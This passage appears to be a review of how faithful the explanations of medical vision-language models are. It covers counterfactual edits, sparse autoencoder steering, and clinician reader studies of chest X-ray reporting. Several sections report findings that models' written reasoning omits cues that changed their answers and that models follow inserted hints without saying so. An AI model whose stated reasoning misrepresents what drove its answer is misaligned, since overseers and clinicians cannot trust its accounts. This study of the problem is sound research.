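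The new benchmark has 300 image–question pairs on everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash again did best, at 0.60, and the other five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six did worst on the spatial questions. Explanations generally scored lower than answers, so models sometimes updated their answer while still citing evidence that was gone. Two human annotators agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those.

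A failed test doesn't always mean the explanation was unfaithful. If the model doesn't detect that the heart is now narrow, its explanation may accurately reflect what it did detect and still fail. Passing is also limited evidence, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, since it means only that these particular edits revealed no inconsistency. The strongest result is when an edit should change the answer and does, because the answer must then depend on something the edit changed.

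The method would need stricter edits for radiology. EDCT-Bench accepts an edited image if fewer than 30% of the pixels outside the target region have changed. Changes within that limit could add or remove a second finding on a chest film, though they may be harmless in a street scene. RadEdit's masks give tighter control over where the image changes.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) found that, on everyday photographs, explanations written after the answer were more faithful than reasoning written before it, even though a later explanation can't have caused the answer. It removed one object from each image and measured how much the model's answer probabilities shifted. On a yes-or-no question, a fall in the probability of Yes from 0.9 to 0.6 would count as a shift of 0.3. It then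 correlated the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the object.

A faithful explanation should mention an object more often when removing it has a large effect on the answer. Averaged over eight open models, the correlation between this effect and mentions of the object on one dataset was 0.303 for explanations written after the answer and 0.200 for reasoning written before it. On the other dataset, the averages were 0.264 and 0.129. Every model had a higher correlation for explanations written after the answer on both datasets, although even these correlations are modest.

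Noise may explain part of the difference. For one of the models, the researchers also ran images through the editor without removing anything. When the explanation came after the answer, the average shift was 0.035 for these images and 0.096 for images with an object removed. When the reasoning came first, the shifts were 0.079 and 0.138, so more than half of the average shift appeared even when nothing was removed. A model that writes new reasoning for each image has more chances to reach a different answer, and that variation would lower the correlation even if the reasoning were just as faithful.

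The result still shows why separate tests are needed for whether the answer depended on the written reasoning and whether that reasoning accurately reports what the answer was based on. An explanation written after the answer has no effect on it, but can still identify the evidence that the model used.

A related test in radiology checks for omissions in the model's reasoning. Bhowal and Mahanta describe work by Moll and colleagues, who added cues such as a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box to questions about chest films, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. If a leaked answer changes the model's response but the reasoning mentions only the lungs, the reasoning has left out the cause of the change. Text cues influenced the explanations more than image cues did, and accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the explanation.

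### Training on stepwise reasoning

Several groups train models on reasoning that follows a radiologist's workflow. *Step-CoT* (Fan, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of about 10,000 chest film studies with seven questions each. The questions cover, in order, whether the film shows an abnormal density, its distribution, pattern, location, shape and associated signs, and the diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 derived the answers and reasoning from the written reports, and a physician checked the labels. The reasoning therefore reflects what a report says and may not match how the radiologist examined the film.

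The training improved accuracy on the diagnosis step, for example from 69.3% to 73.1% for BiomedCLIP. Fan and colleagues' own larger model reached 78.3%, but its sensitivity was only 46.0%, and more than half of the films were normal. On a sample of 200 cases, this model scored 79.8% for diagnosis and a clinician scored 73.1%. That comparison may favour the model, because it had learned from labels produced in the same way as those used for scoring.

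These experiments measure accuracy, not whether the stated steps drive the diagnosis. As evidence of reasoning, Fan and colleagues show attention maps that narrow from the whole film to the lesion over the seven steps, but these have the usual weaknesses of attention maps. Their memory experiment is more relevant. Diagnostic accuracy fell to 65.5% without the memory that carries information between steps. This suggests that the diagnosis benefits from earlier steps, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on the particular answers the model gave in them.

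The larger model stores its prediction at each step before moving on, which makes a direct test fairly easy. A tester could replace a stored prediction of "increased density" with "no abnormality" and see whether the diagnosis changes. Editing the film would also show whether the stored prediction came from the image.

*S-Chain* (2025) addresses faithfulness more directly by requiring the reasoning to use regions that the model has already located. It found that models trained on text alone often named the right kind of anatomy but gave little attention to the box coordinates. Its solution includes a training term that ties the reasoning to the image tokens in the marked region. This could help, but reasoning tied to the right region may still have no effect on the answer.

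*CheXthought* reports that training on radiologists' reasoning and cursor traces improved visual faithfulness. But its test with blacked-out films examines only the answer, so it doesn't show whether the accompanying reasoning names the evidence the model used.

### Closed models

Some of the evidence on closed models comes from text-only questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used closed language models on medical reasoning. They altered the stated reasoning, changed the position of the answer options and inserted hints. The reasoning steps often had no causal effect on the answer, and the models readily followed hints without mentioning them. The position of the options had little effect.

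This suggests that unfaithful reasoning isn't limited to small open models, but it doesn't show how closed models use a chest film. Testers can't fully repeat CoT-Mediate on a closed model unless the provider lets them fill in the start of its reply. They can still give edited reasoning back to the model as evidence, insert hints, and change the finding that the model cites. If the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, those tests apply to the summary, and the hidden reasoning may depend on the film in a different way.

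## Reading and changing the model's internal features

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, so some researchers examine the network's internal features instead, mainly with sparse autoencoders. If switching off a feature that stands for "pleural effusion" removes the mention of effusion from the report, the model probably used that feature to write it. So far, most features have no reliable name, and changing one often changes other parts of the report too.

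### Rebuilding activity from features

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations at every position in the text. In MAIRA-2, this vector has 4,096 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry can respond to several unrelated concepts. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes a common explanation, that networks represent more concepts than the vector has entries. In this account, each concept has its own direction in the vector space, and the directions overlap.

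A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns the activity vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f_k$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ by adding up the active features:

$$\hat x=\sum_k f_k\,d_k+b$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $b$ is a constant. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps most features at zero, since activations are never negative, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

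Suppose the activity vector has only four entries, (1.8, 2.5, 1.0, 0.2), and $b$ is zero.

| Feature | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pleural effusion" | 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 2.4, 0, 0) |
| "Comparison with an earlier film" | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.0, 0) |
| All others | 0 | – | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The two active features add up to (1.8, 2.4, 1.0, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.1, 0, 0.2) and a reconstruction error of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With $\lambda=0.1$, the sparsity term is 0.4 and the total loss is 0.45. The model may still use the remainder, although it belongs to no feature.

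The sparsity term also makes activations smaller than they should be. Many newer autoencoders therefore drop it and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

### Why only a change to the feature is causal evidence

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on many films and store its activity vectors from one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder on these vectors.
3. Show a language model cases where a feature is highly active, and ask it for a short label.
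4. Check the label by asking a language model to predict, on unseen cases, whether the feature is active.
5. Raise or suppress the feature while the model writes a report, and see whether the report changes as the label predicts.

A feature can pass the fourth step without affecting the report. Suppose the "pleural effusion" feature becomes active just after the model writes the word "effusion". The label would predict the feature's activity almost perfectly, but the feature can't have caused the word. A feature could also respond to fluid on the film in a form that later layers don't use. In both cases, suppressing the feature would leave the sentence in place. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes decomposing a model's activity from intervening on it to test causality.

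Changing a feature (steering) can also mislead, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt the generated text. Steering is evidence of what a feature does only if the predicted change appears while the rest of the report stays the same. A change of equal size in a random direction is a useful control.

### Writing reports from features

Abdulaal and colleagues built SAE-Rad, to their knowledge the first system to use these features for radiology reporting. It writes its own reports rather than explaining an existing report model. The RAD-DINO image encoder summarizes the film in one vector, and the autoencoder rewrites that vector using a dictionary of 49,152 features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each feature using the radiologists' reports on the films that activated it most. For a new film, Claude receives the labels of the active features and combines them into a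 report. An online summary, also titled *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, gives an average of 13.6 active features per film.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. The nearest-film baseline copies the report of the most similar training film.

| System | RadFact | 14 types of finding, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest film | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

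One radiologist also reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports by SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the baseline. SAE-Rad's reports needed 7% fewer edits and had almost half the rate of significant errors.

Abdulaal and colleagues call SAE-Rad "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder. The claim is partly justified, because Claude never receives the image, so visual evidence can reach the report only through the active features. But a wrong feature label would make the report misrepresent the encoder's activity, and Claude can add or drop details when it combines the labels.

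The researchers tested the causal role of two features, labelled cardiomegaly and pacemaker. They trained a diffusion model to generate an X-ray from RAD-DINO's vector, then changed one feature and generated the X-ray again. The pacemaker or the enlarged heart appeared and disappeared as the labels predicted. This supports those two labels well, but the other 49,150 features were not tested.

### Features inside MAIRA-2

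Finding features in a model that already writes reports is harder. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the middle layer of MAIRA-2, the grounded report model described earlier. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, and an average of 256 are active at each position. The researchers used GPT-4o to label 99.5% of the features, with 50 examples for each, and scored each label on 200 other examples.

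Only 288 features (1.8%) had labels with an F1 score above 0.75. Another 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as chance. The best labels covered findings such as a tortuous aorta, devices such as chest tubes, and the use of the word "however".

The F1 score expected by chance is arguably higher than 0.5. If a label is so vague that it seems to fit every example, GPT-4o will always predict that the feature is active. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, this gives 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 score of 0.67. One feature, labelled as detailed comparison with prior images, was active at 86.8% of positions and scored 0.67. Bouzid and colleagues also found that the labels tended to be too general, so many features that score a little above 0.5 may not have useful names.

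Two other limitations may have made the result look worse. GPT-4o received only text, with a placeholder for each image. Bouzid and colleagues also report that they accidentally reversed the sizes of the autoencoder's nested groups of features, which seems to have lowered the label scores slightly.

The steering test used 67 features chosen as a best case, mostly ones with very good labels. Steering added ten times the feature's direction to the activity at every position in both the prompt and the report. This is a large change, because the average activity vector in this layer has a length of about 22. If each direction has a length of one, as is usual, the added vector is almost half as long as that average. GPT-4o then compared the reports with and without steering on 7,906 studies.

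The best feature changed only its own topic in 11.3% of reports. Raising the "pleural effusion" feature changed both its topic and something else in 27.4% of reports. Across all features, about 35% of reports didn't change. For at least three features, more than half of the reports changed only in ways unrelated to the label. One of these features supposedly concerned telephoning a doctor about urgent findings. In the example given, raising it added a pneumothorax and a left pleural effusion to the report but didn't add any mention of a phone call.

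A steered report can score well and still be clinically alarming. The feature with the 11.3% success rate stands for clear lungs. In one case, the original report described a new opacity that might be pneumonia, and the steered report said "The lungs are clear." GPT-4o gave this a perfect score, which is fair for a causal test because the label predicted the change, but a hospital could not safely use the feature to control reports.

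The test itself partly explains the low success rate. For example, raising the "pleural effusion" feature should change nothing if the report already describes fluid on both sides. Some side effects also make medical sense, because atelectasis often accompanies an effusion. Features that worked well when raised also tended to work well when suppressed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This suggests that some features control their topics, although topics common in reports may be easier to change in either direction.

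### Steering without names

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose features by their effect and did not name them. They describe their work as the first use of this kind of steering for medical reports, though Bouzid and colleagues had steered MAIRA-2 the year before. They tested three chest X-ray models: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne.

In each of four layers, they took about 500 features whose activity differed most between good and bad reports. They switched off one feature at a time on 100 validation studies and counted the errors. If errors fell, the feature went on a list to suppress, and if errors rose, it went on a list to boost. During the final test, the software sets suppressed features to zero, doubles boosted ones, and adds only the resulting difference to the model's activity $h$:

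$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\hat h_{\text{edited}}-\hat h_{\text{unedited}})$$

Both terms in brackets are reconstructions, so whatever the autoencoder does not capture stays in $h$. In the four-entry example, suppressing "pleural effusion" with $\alpha=1$ would leave (0, 0.1, 1.0, 0.2).

On 3,314 test films, the GREEN score rose from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne. A composite of four scores reportedly rose by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0%, respectively. The 17.0% figure looks too high, because applying the paper's formula to CheXOne's separate scores gives a rise of about 10%.

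For RadVLM, the total number of significant errors went up:

| Error | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| Comparison errors | 265 | 202 |
| All | 15,379 | 16,014 |

GREEN can rise even when errors increase, because it is the number of matched findings divided by matched findings plus errors. A report with three matches and five errors scores 3/8 (37.5%). If steering recovers one missed finding but adds two false ones, the report has four matches and six errors, and its score rises to 40%.

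Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to reduce hallucinations, but false findings rose by 21% on their main model. They argue that the steered reports are more complete and that the extra errors are mostly templated repetition rather than dangerous inventions. Their evidence is the text on which certain features are most active. One of the three features they cite was active in only 43 of 9,951 studies, so it can't account for many of the 1,112 extra false findings. A radiologist would have to read those findings to settle the question. The results were better on IU-Xray, a separate collection, where the same settings reduced RadVLM's total errors by 713.

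Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the features across the three models. The types of error affected by the features to boost overlapped by 65 to 75%, compared with 41 to 58% for the features to suppress. They conclude that models share some ways of producing good reports but hallucinate in different ways. However, features that affect the same types of error may represent different things. In one layer of RadVLM, switching off 494 of the 500 candidate features increased false findings. If almost any disruption has that effect, the features to boost will look alike across models even if they don't share a mechanism.

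An explanation needs features that have a known meaning and that affect the report as that meaning predicts. Bouzid and colleagues named features in MAIRA-2, but changing them often did not alter the report as predicted. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found features that do alter the report, but they do not explain what these features mean.

### Correcting a heatmap with features

Features can also be used to adjust a heatmap. Sula's 2026 TU Wien thesis, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, applies them to TransMM, which combines attention with gradients (Chefer, Gur and Wolf). Sula's method finds the active features in each patch and uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the predicted class's score. These estimates set a gate that strengthens or weakens the patch's attention before TransMM carries it through the layers. Sula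 applied the method to a fine-tuned image classifier and a CLIP model, neither of which writes text.

Sula evaluated the maps with three measures. SaCo, from *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024), sorts pixels into groups by heat and checks whether hotter groups affect the prediction more. Faithfulness correlation hides random sets of pixels and correlates their total heat with the change in the output. Pixel flipping removes the hottest pixels first, like a deletion curve, so lower is better. The project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution*, gives these results for TransMM without and with the correction:

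| Images | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest films | 0.459 → 0.507 (10.5% better) | 0.309 → 0.442 (43.0% better) | 93.17 → 83.06 (10.8% better) |
| Endoscopy | 0.504 → 0.727 (44.3% better) | 0.479 → 0.550 (14.8% better) | 94.50 → 93.31 (1.3% better) |
| Everyday photographs | 0.250 → 0.337 (34.8% better) | 0.314 → 0.358 (14.0% better) | 8.83 → 8.52 (3.5% better) |

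The thesis reports gains of 10.5 to 34.8% on SaCo, 9.7 to 43.0% on faithfulness correlation and 1.8 to 10.8% on pixel flipping. The endoscopy figures on the project page don't fully match these ranges.

On chest films, the gains in SaCo and pixel flipping are almost the same, at 10.5% and 10.8%. SaCo's gain seems much larger when different kinds of image are pooled. Faithfulness correlation has a notably large percentage gain on chest films, partly because its starting value was low, but its absolute gain of 0.133 is also well above SaCo's 0.048.

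The measures also test different things. Pixel flipping depends heavily on how the model reacts to losing pixels. If a classifier stays confident whichever pixels are removed, as the endoscopy scores suggest, even a much better map can hardly lower the curve. SaCo doesn't depend on the order of removal, and it compares groups of patches across the whole map, so its score can also rise when the map improves among the cooler patches.

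Sula chose the layers for each dataset by their validation results on the same three measures, which gives the new method some advantage over plain TransMM. The method also beat randomized controls, so the learned features seem to help. According to a supplement to the work, the method isn't limited to features that match human concepts, so its maps may be more faithful without being easier to put into words.

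### From a named feature to one answer

Labels are a weak point because they usually describe what is present when a feature is active, and the language model that writes them may miss what matters. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) gives the labeller, MedGemma 27B, the images themselves. It then tests whether the correct label ranks above four labels from other features, where guessing would give an average rank of 3. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* increases a feature's activation while the model receives an empty image, then prompts the model to describe the image. The resulting label reflects the feature's effect on the output, but a model that misdescribes images could also mislabel its features.

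Features can also split one concept or mix several. Among the 61 best-labelled features in MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repeats, including two for a raised hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm). Suppressing one of a pair may have no effect if the other still carries the information. Another feature covers congestion, cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, and suppressing it removed all three from a report. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. In a comparison of SAE-Rad versions, RadFact F1 was 29.5% with half the standard number of features, 33.8% with the standard number and 32.2% with twice as many.

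The share of variance that the features leave unexplained varies widely. SAE-Rad's features miss about 16% of the variance in the encoder's vectors, while *PSF-Med* reports only 0.54% for one layer of MedGemma, with about 77 active features per token. But even a small remainder can matter. In the layers that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered, the reconstructions had cosine similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99 with the original activity. Yet reports degraded sharply when the researchers blended in 25% or more of the edited reconstruction instead of adding only the difference.

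A well-named feature still doesn't show which part of the film led to a particular answer. SAE-Rad starts from a single vector for the whole film. Bouzid and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only the last image token of each film, so its features were not fitted to activity at the other positions. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that even with features for every patch, the patch where a feature is active often isn't the one that activated it, because the patches exchange information. They traced each activation back to the patches that caused it. Inserting those patches restored the feature better than inserting the patches where it was most active.

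Explaining one answer requires tracing the whole chain from the image region through the feature to the sentence. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work on such models examined single components or correlations rather than causal chains. In radiology, a tester could take a film on which the model reports a left effusion and hide the base of the left lung. If the effusion feature's activation falls from 3 to 0.5 and the sentence reporting the effusion disappears, the tester can set the activation back to 3 with the region still hidden. If the sentence returns, and a random change of the same size to the model's activations doesn't bring it back, the feature probably carried the evidence from that region. If the sentence doesn't return, the evidence probably reached it through other features, or the report needs other features as well.

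## Testing what explanations do to the clinicians who read them

A researcher may be satisfied with an explanation that traces a sentence back to features inside the network, but a radiologist needs one that helps them accept the model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, so only an experiment with readers can show whether an explanation helps.

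### How an explanation can raise trust and lower accuracy

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 films and gets 80 right. A radiologist either accepts each answer or gives the opposite one. These invented numbers show what an explanation might do:

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
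| Without explanation | 64 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| With explanation | 68 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

With the explanation, the radiologist accepts 84 answers instead of 72, which looks like greater trust. But the radiologist is now correct on 72 films instead of 76. In general,

$$\text{change in accuracy}=p\,\Delta_R-(1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

where $p$ is the share of answers the model gets right, $\Delta_R$ is the change in the share of right answers accepted, and $\Delta_W$ is the same change for wrong answers. Here it is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.04. If the model were right 95% of the time and the radiologist behaved the same way, accuracy would rise by almost 3 points. The same explanation can therefore help in one hospital and do harm in another where the model makes more mistakes.

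Many studies measure trust instead. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) covers seven imaging studies, four of which linked explanations to higher trust. Whether that is good depends on which outputs the clinicians trusted. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians who agreed with the system's diagnosis trusted it more when its reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was only 0.087, but it suggests that trust depends partly on how plausible an explanation seems.

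### Earlier experiments with classifiers and simulated advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the case histories and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. Each clinician saw two cases without a model, three with a standard image classifier and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

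Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Although the heatmaps showed evidence of this bias, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Perhaps clinicians can't tell from a bright patch over the bones that the model is using the patient's age.

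With the biased models, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The upper end is more than half of the accuracy lost with the biased models, so the experiment doesn't rule out that heatmaps help against bias. But even with heatmaps, the clinicians did clearly worse than they had with no model.

An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation. It randomly assigned 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to see either boxes around the important regions of a chest film or a typical film with the same diagnosis for comparison. Each physician read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. The advice supposedly came from an AI tool, but radiologists had prepared the advice and the explanations in advance. The table shows how often the physicians reached the correct diagnosis:

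| Advice | With boxes | With a similar film |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped when the advice was correct, but the result for incorrect advice is inconclusive. It comes from only 191 readings with boxes and 238 with similar films, so each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. With samples this small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The published standard errors of about 1 point seem to have been calculated using all 1,735 readings in the experiment.

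The physicians who saw boxes also spent about 4 seconds less on the advice and agreed with it faster, whether it was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on their confidence or on how useful they found the advice. Surveys can therefore miss an explanation's effect on what clinicians do.

The effect of the boxes also depended on expertise. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the tool gave a low confidence level, and helped the other physicians only if it gave a high one.

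Everyone in this experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation. The boxes could not be faithful, because no model produced them. They still affected the physicians' decisions, so a successful reader study doesn't show whether explanations are faithful.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the map always came last, that increase could have come from looking at the scan a third time.

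### Written reasoning and drafted reports

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on written explanations. In this randomized experiment, radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with radiological images. Some worked without a language model, while others received its diagnosis alone, a differential diagnosis (a comparison of several possible diagnoses) or step-by-step reasoning.

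*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that radiologists performed best at diagnosis when the model showed step-by-step reasoning, which also helped them judge when to rely on it. Differential diagnoses, a format radiologists know well, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. LMU Klinikum (2026), a hospital in Munich, likewise warns in its account of the study that short answers and bare lists can foster misplaced confidence.

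Like boxes, a model's reasoning can help radiologists catch errors even if it isn't faithful, because they can check it against the film. For example, reviewers caught more of the ARIVE model's faulty reports when they could see its intermediate steps.

But fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a South Korean study in which radiologists who specialized in the type of scan resisted well-written explanations of wrong diagnoses, while other radiologists accepted them. If that is right, results from specialists may not apply to a general radiologist on a night shift.

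Studies of vision-language models that write out their reasoning have mostly measured clinicians' time and opinions. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gave expert radiologists either a list of predicted abnormalities or the model's full reasoning with a draft report. The radiologists saved substantial time when they had the reasoning and draft, especially on abnormal films. However, they could copy and edit the draft, so the reasoning may have contributed little to the saving.

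In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported taking an average of 26.25 minutes to interpret a CT scan and write the report without the model, and 13.13 minutes with its reasoning and an editable draft. Halving the time would be valuable if accuracy stayed the same, but the paper describes these results as preliminary perceptions and leaves accuracy and safety to a separate evaluation.

Both studies also asked radiologists whether the AI had biased them, a question that the *Radiology* experiment suggests clinicians can't reliably answer. In the chest film study, the radiologists' initial conclusions often matched the model's, so few cases could show what they do when the model is wrong.

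### The "false hope" argument

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of individual cases give clinicians false assurance. A heatmap shows which pixels influenced the model's output, but not which feature in them mattered. If the map highlights a cloudy patch of lung, the clinician will probably assume that the model detected pneumonia, because that is what the clinician sees there. The map is therefore a poor way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The paper concludes that clinicians should base their trust on thorough validation of the model, and that explanations are more useful for studying its general behaviour.

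In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues make a related argument, cautioning against requiring explanations for black-box models. When a second algorithm produces the explanation, the black box still makes the decision, and clinicians may only feel that they understand it better. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

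Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers should validate every model thoroughly and that explanations can help them do it, so nobody has to choose between the two. A developer who finds that a model relies on something clinically implausible can discard the model before starting an expensive trial. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* gives an example of such a check, in which a researcher examines whether a classifier uses the heart to detect cardiomegaly.

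This reply is sound, but Ghassemi and colleagues already accept that explanations can help at this level. Developers also need faithful maps, or they may miss the shortcut they are looking for. Pérez-García and colleagues showed a classifier's reliance on chest tubes by editing the films, without using a heatmap.

The second reply is that clinicians need something to check. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, though it finds current methods somewhat unsatisfactory. Cinà and colleagues note that a clinician can assess a prediction based on a patient's weight and blood glucose because each number has a clear meaning. They concede that this is much harder for images. Even if a map highlights the kidney, the model may have used something else in the same area.

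Validation can show a radiologist that a model is right 90% of the time, but not which answers are wrong. Explanations might help with that. If the model's heatmaps look sensible for 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, an answer with a sensible map is still 90% likely to be right. The map has added no information, though it may have made the radiologist more confident. If the maps instead looked sensible for only 30% of the wrong answers, an answer with a sensible map would be 96% likely to be right, and one without would be 72% likely. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether explanations look different when the model is wrong, and whether clinicians notice.

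Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians often don't notice when a model's reasoning is faulty, at least when the explanation is a heatmap. Cinà and colleagues would respond by training clinicians better. They compare explanations to p-values, which researchers often misuse, and argue that misuse isn't a good reason to abandon significance testing. Training might help, but a developer who relies on it should test the explanations on clinicians who have had it. Written reasoning and bounding boxes are more promising than heatmaps because they are easier to check.

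### What regulators ask for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Developers should check how the version in force applies to medical devices.

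Neither article requires a heatmap or any other particular method. A developer could include a heatmap in the information it provides, but the heatmap could not replace the information on accuracy and risks. An unfaithful heatmap might work against the Act's aims by encouraging a user to misinterpret the output.

Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, developers should make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles that define transparency more broadly, to include a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic.

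In practice, the FDA has not insisted on explanations. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the agency had cleared or approved used black-box models. A heatmap would do little to meet a request for the model's logic, because it shows a location but not the reasoning.

### What a developer should report

A developer who claims that an explanation helps should compare readers who see it with readers who see the same model output without it. Random assignment is better than always showing the explanation last. Both groups should receive the same draft report, so that any time saved comes from the explanation rather than the draft.

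A third group could see a sham explanation, such as a heatmap made from the film of another patient with the same finding. If the sham helps as much as the real map, the benefit doesn't come from information about the patient's own film.

A study of how explanations affect clinicians must include wrong AI outputs. Otherwise, an explanation that made readers accept everything would get a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave readers only correct advice, a limitation it acknowledges. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) has a better design because it tests written explanations, saliency maps and both together in cases where the AI and its explanations can each be wrong. Including poor explanations matters because they could also lead a radiologist to reject a correct output.

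Studies should report results for right and wrong model outputs separately, with confidence intervals. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong outputs that readers reject, a study with the usual 80% power requires about 385 readings of wrong outputs per group. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, each group requires about 7,700 readings in total, and more once the analysis allows for each reader contributing many of them.

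Developers can reduce this number by including more wrong outputs than occur in practice, then using the formula above to estimate the effect at the model's real accuracy. But readers who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the report should give the study's error rate and what readers knew about it.

The report should also give the readers' specialty and experience, their accuracy without the model and the time they took. If the developer claims that the explanation shows what the model used, the report needs occlusion or editing results for the same model and the same kind of explanation.
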